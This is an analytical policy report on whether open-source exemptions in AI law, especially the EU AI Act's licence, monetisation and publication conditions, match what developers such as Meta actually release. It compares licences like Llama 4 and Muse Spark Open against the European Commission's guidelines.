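# Do legal exemptions for open-source AI match what developers actually release?

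## What a model release contains and what an exemption is

Open-source AI, in the loosest sense, is AI that people outside the company that made it can download, run and change. With many of the best-known AI products, the company instead keeps the model on its own servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Governments have begun to regulate both kinds, and several laws and bills exempt open-source AI from duties that other AI must meet.

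Developers use "open source" for very different releases. Most models with this label are open-weight models, meaning the public can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Developers usually don't release the training data. Some licences limit what users may do with the weights, and some developers make users fill in a form before downloading them. An exemption that lawmakers wrote for one kind of release may therefore cover another.

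### The parts of a release

To train a language model, a developer picks a network design, gathers a huge amount of text, and runs code that feeds the text through the network, adjusting billions of weights until the network predicts the text well. The developer then decides which of the resulting files and papers to publish, and on what terms.

- Weights let an outsider run the model on their own hardware and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.
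- The architecture, the plan of the network's layers and connections, tells them how to fit the weights together into something that works.
- Inference code turns a prompt into an answer, so outsiders can run the model the way its developer does.
- Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training, and a group with enough hardware can repeat the process or vary it.
- Training data lets outsiders search what the model learned from (for private records, say, or leaked test questions) and train a new version without the offending material.
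- Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training, and with them a researcher can trace when an ability or a fault appeared.
- Documentation tells users what the model is for, how the developer built it and where it tends to fail.
- Evaluation results give outsiders scores to check against their own tests, provided the developer also explains how it ran them.
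- The licence settles what people may lawfully do with the files once they have them.
- Conditions of access settle who gets the files at all: anyone with the link or, under gated access, only users who register, accept terms or win approval.

A developer can release some of these parts and withhold others. A fully open model is one whose developer releases the weights, training data, training code and documentation. *MusGO* (Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) graded each part of 16 music-generating models. Every model came with a paper or technical report, but six came with neither source code nor weights, and only one had fully open training data.

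The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) notes that with only a model's weights, users can run it locally or pay a host of their choice to run it, and can fine-tune it without sharing their data. It adds that they cannot fully inspect why the model gives a certain answer, because part of the explanation lies in code and data they don't have.

### Why "open source" is clear for software and disputed for AI

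Programmers write software as source code, which a machine translates into a form that computers can run. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves software licences, has maintained a definition of open source since the late 1990s. The definition requires the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Someone who has the source can read it, fix a bug and rebuild the program. Checking whether a program is open source therefore means checking that the source is there and that the licence lets people use it freely, and both checks are quick for most software.

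A model's weights, though, are produced by training, not written by a person, and it isn't obvious what counts as their source. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data is the source code, since the data is how the model "gets programmed". The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* calls this a misunderstanding because, although data matters for studying a model, practitioners who modify a trained model don't necessarily go back to the data. Even the Free Software Foundation, which is stricter about data than the Initiative, said at the FOSDEM software conference that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code.

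Both sides are partly right, because the preferred form depends on the modification. A hospital that wants a model to write in its house style needs the weights and a few thousand examples. Someone who wants to find out whether the model was trained on particular patient records, and to build a version that wasn't, needs the training data and the training code.

The licence is also harder to check. A software licence rests on copyright, but inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis of the European rules, argues that weights fit no established legal category because they are not quite code, nor a database in the ordinary sense, nor a creative work. If nobody legally owns the weights, it is unclear what rights a licence to them grants.

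### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the matter in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, after a process that the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) says drew over 100 participants from 27 countries. The definition carries over four freedoms from the free software movement: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms real, the Open Source Initiative requires three things:

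- Parameters, including the weights, under terms that the Initiative approves.
- The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an approved licence.
- "Data information", detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The data information must describe where all the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, even for data that the developer cannot share. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply, including for a fee, and state where to get each. A release that contains only weights does not meet the definition, however permissive its licence, and the Initiative does not call it "open source weights" either.

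The definition should be clearer about whether developers must share the data itself. Its text refers to describing and listing data, but the Open Source Initiative's FAQ goes further and sorts data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may lawfully copy and redistribute. If data is public but not free to redistribute, or if a third party sells it, they must say where to find it. They must describe data they cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail for another hospital to assemble a matching set from its own patients.

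Volunteers tested a late draft of the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they had missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications and says it will not review individual systems.

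Critics who find the definition too weak mostly object to the missing training data. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argues that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set, and that the Initiative weakened its standard so that some existing systems could meet it. Kühn wanted the Initiative to publish recommendations and wait. The Free Software Foundation, quoted at length in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), will not call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data is free too. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, and that using such a system may be excusable, but would still call the system nonfree.

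The Open Source Initiative's reply is largely legal. European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works without letting them redistribute copies. Patients may consent to having their records used in training but not published. A work in the public domain in one country may be protected in another. In a discussion of the Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, its EU policy analyst, Jordan Maris, adds that under a strict data rule, a single copyrighted image included by accident could immediately make every model trained on a dataset proprietary.

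These are real obstacles, and Kühn concedes not knowing whether free training data is the only acceptable answer. But they justify withholding only some data, and the critics worry about developers who would withhold as much as they can. One critic replied to Maris that the categories for purchasable and private data leave "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance". Maris knew of no compliant system that withheld its dataset. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only developers who have chosen to comply so far, and is weak evidence of what a large company would do if a legal exemption depended on the wording.

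Meta, by contrast, told reporters that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older ones don't capture the complexity of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Meta has an interest in a looser definition because it releases Llama's weights without fully disclosing what went into them. But others also argue that definitions can be too strict. Batlle-Roca and colleagues report the argument that strict requirements exclude models that still contribute something useful to open development.

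Many developers attach use restrictions, clauses that forbid using a model for harassment, disinformation or malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the roughly 650,000 with a licence, 12.1% carried such clauses and 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. These restrictions conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, so a model that carries them fails the definition even if its developer publishes every file.

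Some people would drop the single label. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, told FOSS Force (2025) that openness makes sense only for individual components, each with its own rights and licences. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework works roughly this way, listing 17 components and sorting releases into three classes. According to inno3, the lowest class requires only weights and architecture, while the highest requires the raw datasets. The Open Source Initiative answers that open source is a threshold that a release either meets or doesn't.

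The graded view seems to describe models more accurately, but the threshold has a practical advantage in law because a developer needs to know whether a duty applies. A legislature could still tie different duties to different parts of a release.

The Initiative's definition does not bind anyone yet. The Initiative holds no trademark on "open source" and cannot stop a company from using the words. It is still discussing the definition's future, and held the first of a new series of meetings, the *Open Source AI Salon*, in North Carolina in October 2026. Legislators did not wait for an agreed definition. Maris, who worked on the AI Act's open-source exemption before joining the Initiative, recalls that at the time "nobody knew what Open Source AI meant". The Act's own test depends on the licence and on public weights, and does not mention training data.

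### Three ways a law can treat open models

In law, an exemption ordinarily releases someone from a duty that would otherwise apply. AI laws can spare open developers in more than one way, and the differences matter as much as the definition.

A law can exclude open models from its scope, leaving their developers with no duties under it. A small difference in what a developer releases can then determine whether the model meets the law's definition of open, and so whether the developer has all of the law's duties or none.

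Partial relief is narrower, in that the law still covers the developer of an open model but lifts some listed paperwork duties. The AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. This makes good sense where the release already supplies what the lifted duty would have produced. Requiring a developer to write a private description of a model for its business customers achieves little if the full description is online. If the developer has published only weights, the relief removes the paperwork even though the release does not supply the information it would have contained.

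Other laws have no open-source exemption and set their scope by size. Such a law might cover any developer that exceeds a set amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or a set revenue. A university lab with a small open model would fall outside the law, while a large company would be covered whether or not it publishes its weights. Legislators then don't have to define open source, but they can still burden open developers by accident if they write duties with hosted models in mind. A company can't switch off a model that thousands of people have copied, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

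Either kind of relief also gives developers a reason to claim the open-source label. inno3 argues that a broad legal definition rewards "open-washing", which means advertising a model as open while keeping most of its parts secret.

### Three questions for each case

How well a legal exemption fits a release depends on whether the release's parts, licence and conditions of access qualify it, whether the qualifying feature changes the risk of misuse, and whether that feature helps independent safety research.

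The last two questions need asking separately because definitions of open source were not written to answer them. The Open Source Initiative says that its definition does not enforce responsible development, and that safety and regulation are "a separate conversation". A lawmaker who borrows the term gets a test of users' freedom, which may or may not correspond to how dangerous a model is.

In this report, misuse risk means the likelihood and severity of harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help, beyond what they could have caused if the developer had not released it. It excludes accidents and other unintended harm. A feature of a release changes misuse risk if it changes who can get the model, what the model can do for them, or whether its safeguards (measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks) stay in place.

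Independent safety research is done by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls, and who can choose their questions and publish their findings without its approval. They may test a model for dangerous abilities, look for the causes of its failures or develop ways to make it safer. A feature helps them if it gives them access to something they couldn't otherwise examine, or the legal right to examine it. The same feature can also raise the risk of misuse. For example, a researcher who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards to test how robust they are, but anyone else who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards too.

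## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption and its conditions

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relieves open-source developers in two main ways. It excludes some AI systems from its scope, though this exclusion removes very little. It also exempts the providers of some general-purpose AI models from part of their paperwork. (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market, which includes offering it for download.) The exemption matters more to the companies and institutes behind well-known open models, and it depends on what their licences allow and what they publish.

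### Systems and models

The Act calls the trained network a model, and calls something people use that contains a model a system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content and tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

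Nearly all the Act's requirements for AI systems apply to these categories. The developer of a spam filter has almost no duties under the Act whether or not the code is open, so the exemption removes little beyond a duty to support AI literacy among staff. A company that publishes high-risk hiring software under an open licence has the same duties as a company that sells it. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption "surprisingly limited", which seems right.

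Article 2(12) covers systems, so someone who publishes only a model cannot use it. The exemption for models is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), and it matters only if the model is general-purpose, since other models don't have the duties it removes. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even with ten times that compute, because it does just one kind of task.

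For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation. Its draft had used several smaller models as reference points, but the Commission concluded that these were research projects by academic groups and nonprofits and did not represent the models the Act should cover. Many university models therefore need no exemption, regardless of how open they are.

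Most people who adapt an open model don't need the exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they need to document only what they changed.

### The duties lifted and the duties kept

A provider who qualifies for the exemption is free of three duties:

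- Writing technical documentation about the model and keeping it up to date, so that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities can see it on request.
- Giving information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products.
- Appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it.

Even under the exemption, a provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' decisions to reserve their works from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to Recital 104, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, legislators kept these duties because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about how the developer complied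 with copyright law.

Providers must summarize their training content on a European Commission template. A footnote in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that this applies to open-source providers too. The Commission expects the summary to describe public and private datasets for rightsholders and to list all the large public ones. A newspaper could use it to judge whether to suspect that a developer used its archive. The summary contains much less than the "data information" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

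The exemption doesn't apply to providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. These providers must also test their models, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require providers of other general-purpose models, open or closed, to reduce the risk of misuse, so the exemption cannot weaken a safety duty. It means that regulators and the companies that build on the model get less information.

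### The four rights in the licence

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission describes this as licensing that uses copyright to spread a model widely and encourage others to develop it further. In practice, the licence must grant four rights, and the provider loses the exemption if any of them is missing.

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions, although the provider may verify users for security reasons if it does so fairly. Use means that the provider will not charge for use or restrict it through intellectual property rights. Modification means that anyone may alter the model without paying. Distribution means that people may pass on the model or their altered version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

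The Commission accepts both permissive and share-alike licences for the open-source exemption. A permissive licence lets a company take the model, improve it and sell the result under closed terms. A share-alike licence requires anyone who distributes the model or a version of it to use the same or comparable terms.

The guidelines also list restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- Allowing only non-commercial use or only research.
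- Forbidding users to redistribute the model or its components.
- Requiring an additional licence from companies whose user numbers exceed a threshold, as Meta's Llama licences do.
- Requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

These restrictions have little to do with misuse, since a criminal is unlikely to reach a threshold of hundreds of millions of monthly users and won't obey a research-only licence. Their effect on independent researchers varies. A research-only licence lets a university test the model but may exclude a commercial auditor. A ban on redistribution would keep a researcher from publishing an altered model for others to check a result. A user threshold hardly affects research. The list protects people's freedom to build on a model, which helps safety research where researchers need the same freedom.

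### Safety restrictions on use

The condition on use is harder to apply because two paragraphs of the European Commission's guidelines conflict. Under paragraph 80, a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" other than those that ensure attribution and comparable terms for copies. Paragraph 84 lets licensors add safety terms that restrict use where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular users.

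A licence that allows any use of a model except developing biological weapons would fail under paragraph 80 alone, because the ban has nothing to do with attribution or the terms for copies, but it would almost certainly pass under paragraph 84. A licence that bans using the model to train a competitor's model would fail under both, because that ban protects the developer rather than the public.

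Other clauses are hard to justify even under paragraph 84. A ban on "disinformation" addresses a real danger, but the term is vague, and the developer may end up deciding case by case what it covers. A ban on all military use would stop an army from using the model in a field hospital as well as in a weapon. An acceptable-use policy that the developer can rewrite at any time hardly rests on objective criteria, even if the current version is reasonable.

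The strict reading has a decent argument behind it. Article 53(2) mentions no safety exceptions to its requirement that the licence allow use of the model. Recital 102 accepts licences that make users credit the original provider and respect comparable terms of distribution, but it mentions no other conditions. Safety clauses also conflict with the ordinary meaning of open source, and legislators could have written a different meaning into the Act if they wanted one.

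The case for the lenient reading is that paragraph 84 would have no effect if paragraph 80 were absolute. The Commission writes there that a licence must "generally" permit use for any purpose, and then describes the exception. Lawyers usually read a specific rule as qualifying a general one, and the Commission says it will base its enforcement on these guidelines. A provider with a narrow safety clause can therefore reasonably expect the AI Office to accept it. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider can avoid this uncertainty by using a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use.

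How the exemption is interpreted could affect many releases, since McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions on about 79,000 models. Most of these are probably too small, or too lightly modified, for their developers to have provider duties. The ones that matter are the large original models that others are derived from.

Allowing safety clauses probably does little to reduce misuse. Someone who intends to write malware can download the model and ignore the licence, and the clause doesn't limit what the model can do or prevent anyone from removing its safeguards. The clause may give the developer grounds to sue, and may deter a company with a reputation to protect. It could also obstruct safety research, because a researcher who tests how well a model writes malware might break a clause that forbids generating it. The guidelines don't require licensors to make an exception for such tests,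 though a clause without one would be hard to defend as proportionate.

### Charging for the model

The condition that providers must not monetise the model appears in Recital 103, not in Article 53(2). Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot add requirements to its articles, so this condition has a weaker legal basis than the licence rights. However, a licence that makes people pay for access would fail the licence-rights condition anyway.

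The recital is also broader than the guidelines. It denies the exemption to components that a provider sells "or otherwise monetised, including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this would disqualify a developer that gives away its weights and earns money by helping companies install them. The European Commission takes a narrower view, under which the question is mostly whether users have to pay. It counts these arrangements as monetisation:

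- Academics use the model for free, but commercial or large-scale users pay.
- Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access to the model.
- The provider charges for technical services without which the model would not work.
- Only the provider hosts the model, on a site where users pay or see paid advertisements.

The Commission also generally treats collecting users' personal data as a form of payment. Providers can charge for optional services, including support, extensions and premium versions with advanced features, as long as the model stays free and usable without them. Transactions between microenterprises don't count as monetisation, and under the recital, neither does merely putting a model in an open repository.

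The narrower view seems necessary for the exemption to be useful. Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes one will usually want some related income, for example from selling hosted access. Under the guidelines, such a company can qualify as long as anyone can also download the weights for free and run them elsewhere. It could even keep a better version for paying customers, though the exemption would cover only the free one.

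Two other EU laws base their treatment of open-source software on whether it is part of a commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, covers open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and gives lighter duties to foundations and similar bodies that maintain software for commercial use. The Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the AI Act, by contrast, even one of the world's largest companies can qualify for the exemption if it really gives the model away.

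Neither approach helps much in judging the risk of misuse, because a free model is equally useful to a criminal whether a charity or a corporation developed it. The AI Act's approach does help researchers, who can get the model for free.

### What the provider must publish

The last condition is that the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The European Commission adds that this material must be clear and specific enough for people to use, modify and distribute the model. Weights published without an explanation of how to load them would not qualify.

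Usage information must cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations. It should also cover the technical means of building the model into a product, such as instructions, tools and suitable settings. Training code, training data, intermediate checkpoints and evaluation results are not on the list.

In recital 102, legislators gave two reasons for the exemption. The first is that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a model with public weights, architecture and usage information "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency". The European Commission uses the second reason to explain why the exemption covers transparency duties in particular. If that reason is sound, the information a provider publishes should roughly replace the documentation it no longer has to write.

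The Act's annexes make it possible to compare what developers release with the documentation the Act requires. Annex XI lists what the documentation for authorities must contain, and Annex XII lists what companies building on the model must receive. Article 53 adds some items, such as evaluation results for the authorities.

| Information | Owed to authorities | Owed to companies building on the model | Public under the exemption |
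|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes, with maximum size | Yes |
| Instructions and tools for integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities and limitations | Intended tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes, with the reasons for them | Not listed | Not required |
| Training and testing data | Type, origin, filtering, amount, selection and checks for bias | Type, origin and filtering | Only the separate training-data summary |
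| Training compute and time | Yes | Not listed | Not required |
| Energy consumption | Yes, at least as an estimate | Not listed | Not required |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed | Not required |

The replacement is fairly good for companies building on the model. They can read how to connect the model to their product, and with the weights they can run their own tests before committing to it, which they could not do with a document alone. They mainly lose an account of how the provider filtered its data. A company making a tool for doctors might want to know whether the provider removed unreliable medical websites, and the public summary may not include that information.

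For authorities, published weights are a poor replacement for documentation. Nobody can determine a model's training methods, energy consumption or the reasons for its design from its weights. The lack of a figure for training compute is especially important, because a model loses the exemption if it is classed as having systemic risk, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. An official can estimate the compute from the number of weights and the number of training tokens, but the exemption doesn't require a provider to publish the number of tokens. Providers must notify the Commission when a model exceeds the threshold, and the AI Office can ask any provider for information, but an exempt provider has had no duty to keep that information on file.

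Independent researchers, by contrast, lose nothing when the exemption frees a provider from writing these documents, because they would never have received them. The technical documentation goes to authorities on request, and Article 53(7) requires authorities to keep it confidential. The other set goes to companies that intend to build on the model. Researchers gain weights that they can run, alter and examine from the inside, so the exemption is easier to justify as an incentive for safety research than by its official rationale.

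The exemption is an incomplete incentive, however, because a provider that publishes its training data, code and checkpoints gets the same relief as one that publishes only weights and a good manual. If legislators wanted the exemption to reward transparency, they could have kept the duty to document training methods for providers that don't publish them. A provider with a public technical report and code would already have met that duty.

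Publishing the weights is also the only condition that clearly increases the risk of misuse, because it lets people run a model where its developer can't monitor it and remove its safeguards. The Act addresses this risk by excluding models with systemic risk from the exemption. Other models can qualify whether they have strong safeguards or none.

### Fines and information requests

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or recall the model from the market. A recall would work badly for an open model that people have already copied.

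Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or have systemic risk, drafted the necessary documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

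Requests like these make it risky to claim the exemption wrongly. A provider that believed its licence qualified may have written no technical documentation, prepared no information for the companies using its model and appointed no representative in the EU. If the AI Office then decided that one licence clause restricted use disproportionately, the provider would be in breach of several duties. A cautious provider might write the documentation anyway, but then the exemption would save it very little work.

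Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This matters especially for open models, because people keep downloading old ones, such as BLOOM and Falcon, for years. The Commission does not expect these providers to retrain a model if they cannot redo what they did in the past. If they no longer have some information about the training data, or recovering it would take disproportionate effort, they must disclose and justify the gap in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

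### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to simplify it and delay parts of it. The regulation left the open-source provisions in Articles 2(12), 53(2) and 54(6) unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to that article. Several of the regulation's amendments do affect open-source developers, however.

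The most important change adds two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Article 2(12) does not exempt open-source systems from Article 5, so the bans apply to them too. A provider breaks the bans if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no "significant technical modification".

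Unlike the exemption for models, this rule depends directly on safeguards. The European Parliament and Council say that possible measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and blocking certain outputs. When people get around these safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective steps. What is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. This is sensible, since a developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. But a lot depends on what counts as a significant modification. If a user can disable a filter by deleting one line of code, the provider should probably have foreseen it. If the user has to fine-tune the model on thousands of new images, the provider has a much better defence, though many cases will fall between these two.

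The amendments also postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Open-source systems in that category get the same delay as commercial ones.

In a less noticed change, the European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 25(4), which covers suppliers to high-risk systems, and added breaches of it to the list of offences that can lead to fines. The paragraph requires a company that makes a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists it among the Act's open-source provisions. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, and *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish standard documentation such as model cards. The exemption does not cover general-purpose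 models, even open ones, and the rewritten paragraph keeps that exclusion.

As a result, a provider can be exempt from the general duty to inform companies that build on its model, yet still need a written agreement with any that uses it in a high-risk system. Requiring an agreement may be justified for a medical device, whose maker needs to know a great deal about its components. But a developer who posts weights for anyone to download may never learn that a manufacturer has used them in one, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

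## Llama and other models under restrictive licences

Since 2023, Meta has published its Llama language models under its own licences and has regularly called the models open source. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, sets a limit on company size, bans many uses, controls how people name some of their own models and denies rights to Europeans. It fails the European Commission's conditions in several places, some much more clearly than others.

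Llama 4 would probably qualify for the exemption if not for its licence. Its weights are public, and the European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, lists a model card that describes the architecture and gives the other information expected of it. The index lists no datasheet on the training data and no scientific paper, but the exemption requires neither.

### The Llama 4 licence

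Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires any company with "greater than 700 million monthly active users" in the month before Llama 4's release to get a separate licence, which Meta may refuse to grant. The count includes all the products of the company and its affiliates, whether or not they use Llama. Because the count is taken only once, a start-up that later passes the threshold with an app built on Llama 4 won't need the extra licence for that version. In effect, the clause applies to a handful of Meta's largest competitors. Fortune (2023) called the same threshold in Llama 2 a "move to lock out rivals", and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* also includes it.

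The Commission lists user thresholds among the terms that disqualify a licence, so Llama 4's threshold alone is enough to rule out the exemption. The threshold protects Meta's market position but does not address misuse. It may also obstruct some safety research, since a team at Google or Microsoft would need Meta's permission to study the model.

The licence also requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, which is on a separate web page. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans, among many other things, spam, fake reviews, impersonation and passing off the model's output as human work. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the policy also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, such as a city's electric grid.

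Even on the lenient reading of the guidelines, each ban would have to be a proportionate response to a significant risk. The infrastructure ban is fairly easy to defend, since a bad decision could cut off a city's power, although it also rules out cautious uses where an engineer checks every step. The ban on passing off output as human work is much harder to defend, because it covers harmless acts such as delivering a birthday speech drafted by Llama as one's own. Meta also defines disinformation so broadly that an honest mistake could count, since the definition includes false information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive".

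Most of the attribution duties look acceptable, because the guidelines allow a licence to require credit to the author. Anyone who distributes Llama 4 must include the licence and a notice file, and products built on it must prominently display "Built with Llama". The naming rule goes further. If a developer trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it, the new model's name must begin with "Llama", even though Meta accepts that the model might contain no part of Llama. The guidelines allow limited conditions on copies and altered versions of a model, but it isn't clear that they allow conditions on a separate one. If a second company adopted the same rule, nobody could distribute a model trained on both companies' outputs and obey both licences. The rule does help researchers slightly, because if they find a fault in Llama that could pass to models trained on its outputs, they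 can use the names to find those models.

The restriction on Europeans applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so the rights to them "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its principal place of business there. The exemption requires that anyone interested can obtain the model, and it is hard to see how a licence that excludes EU residents could meet that condition.

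According to Meta, an American company can have developers in its EU office build a product on Llama 4 and can sell that product throughout the EU. Its employees who live in the EU can use the model at work but not for their own projects. Europeans may encounter the model's faults in American products, but a university in Leuven has no right under the licence to study the weights. The clause restricting EU use is probably the most damaging one for safety research, and it does little to prevent misuse because a European criminal can download a copy anyway.

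### How excluding the EU moves the duties

A developer may also try to keep a model out of the EU to avoid duties under the AI Act. Ordinarily, the developer remains the model's provider when another company builds it into a product for the EU market. But under paragraph 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market anyway becomes the model's provider.

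If a Dutch company builds a customer-service chatbot on a general-purpose model whose licence forbids any use in the EU, the company has all of a provider's duties. These include the training-data summary, even though the company did not train the model and may not know what the data contained. It can't claim the open-source exemption, because the licence doesn't give access to everyone. It has also breached the licence, unless it made a private deal with the developer.

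The rule makes some sense, since without it a model could reach Europeans with nobody responsible for it. But it gives the duties to a company that often can't perform them. Its main effect will probably be to discourage European companies from using such models.

Llama 4 probably doesn't fall under paragraph 59. Meta excludes European companies and individuals but expressly allows others to sell Llama products there, so it has not excluded the EU market. If that is right, Meta is still Llama 4's provider and cannot use the exemption. Because Llama 4 is one of the older models, Meta has until August 2027 to comply in full.

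Tencent's 2024 licence for its Hunyuan-Large model is closer to what paragraph 59 describes. It grants rights only within a territory that excludes the EU, and forbids use of the model or its outputs by anyone outside that territory. A company that put Hunyuan-Large into a European product would struggle to argue that Tencent was the provider.

### What Meta releases now

Meta's newer models, called Muse, have very different licence terms. The first, Muse Spark, was proprietary when it came out in April 2026. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), calls this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as open source, and it probably meets the AI Act's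 test.

In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) accurately calls it open-weight and not open source. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes the terms. Developers can adapt the model or ship it in their own software for free. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once the company's gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

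The label is probably fine as a form of credit, but the hosting clause requires a separate commercial licence for a particular use, and the Commission says such a requirement disqualifies a licence. The military ban would also be hard to justify, for the reasons in the previous section. Meta therefore can't claim the exemption for Muse Spark Open.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta's terms therefore get tighter as its models get stronger. Worry about either misuse or income could explain this, though the hosting clause is mainly about income.

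The clause could still matter for safety. Running Muse Spark Open takes about two top-end Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so many researchers will rent access from a host. Meta named seven hosting platforms at launch, so access isn't scarce. Unlike Meta, hosts can see what their customers ask for, and an agreement with the largest hosts could require them to watch for misuse. But under the condition Riley reports, a host with revenue below the limit needs no agreement.

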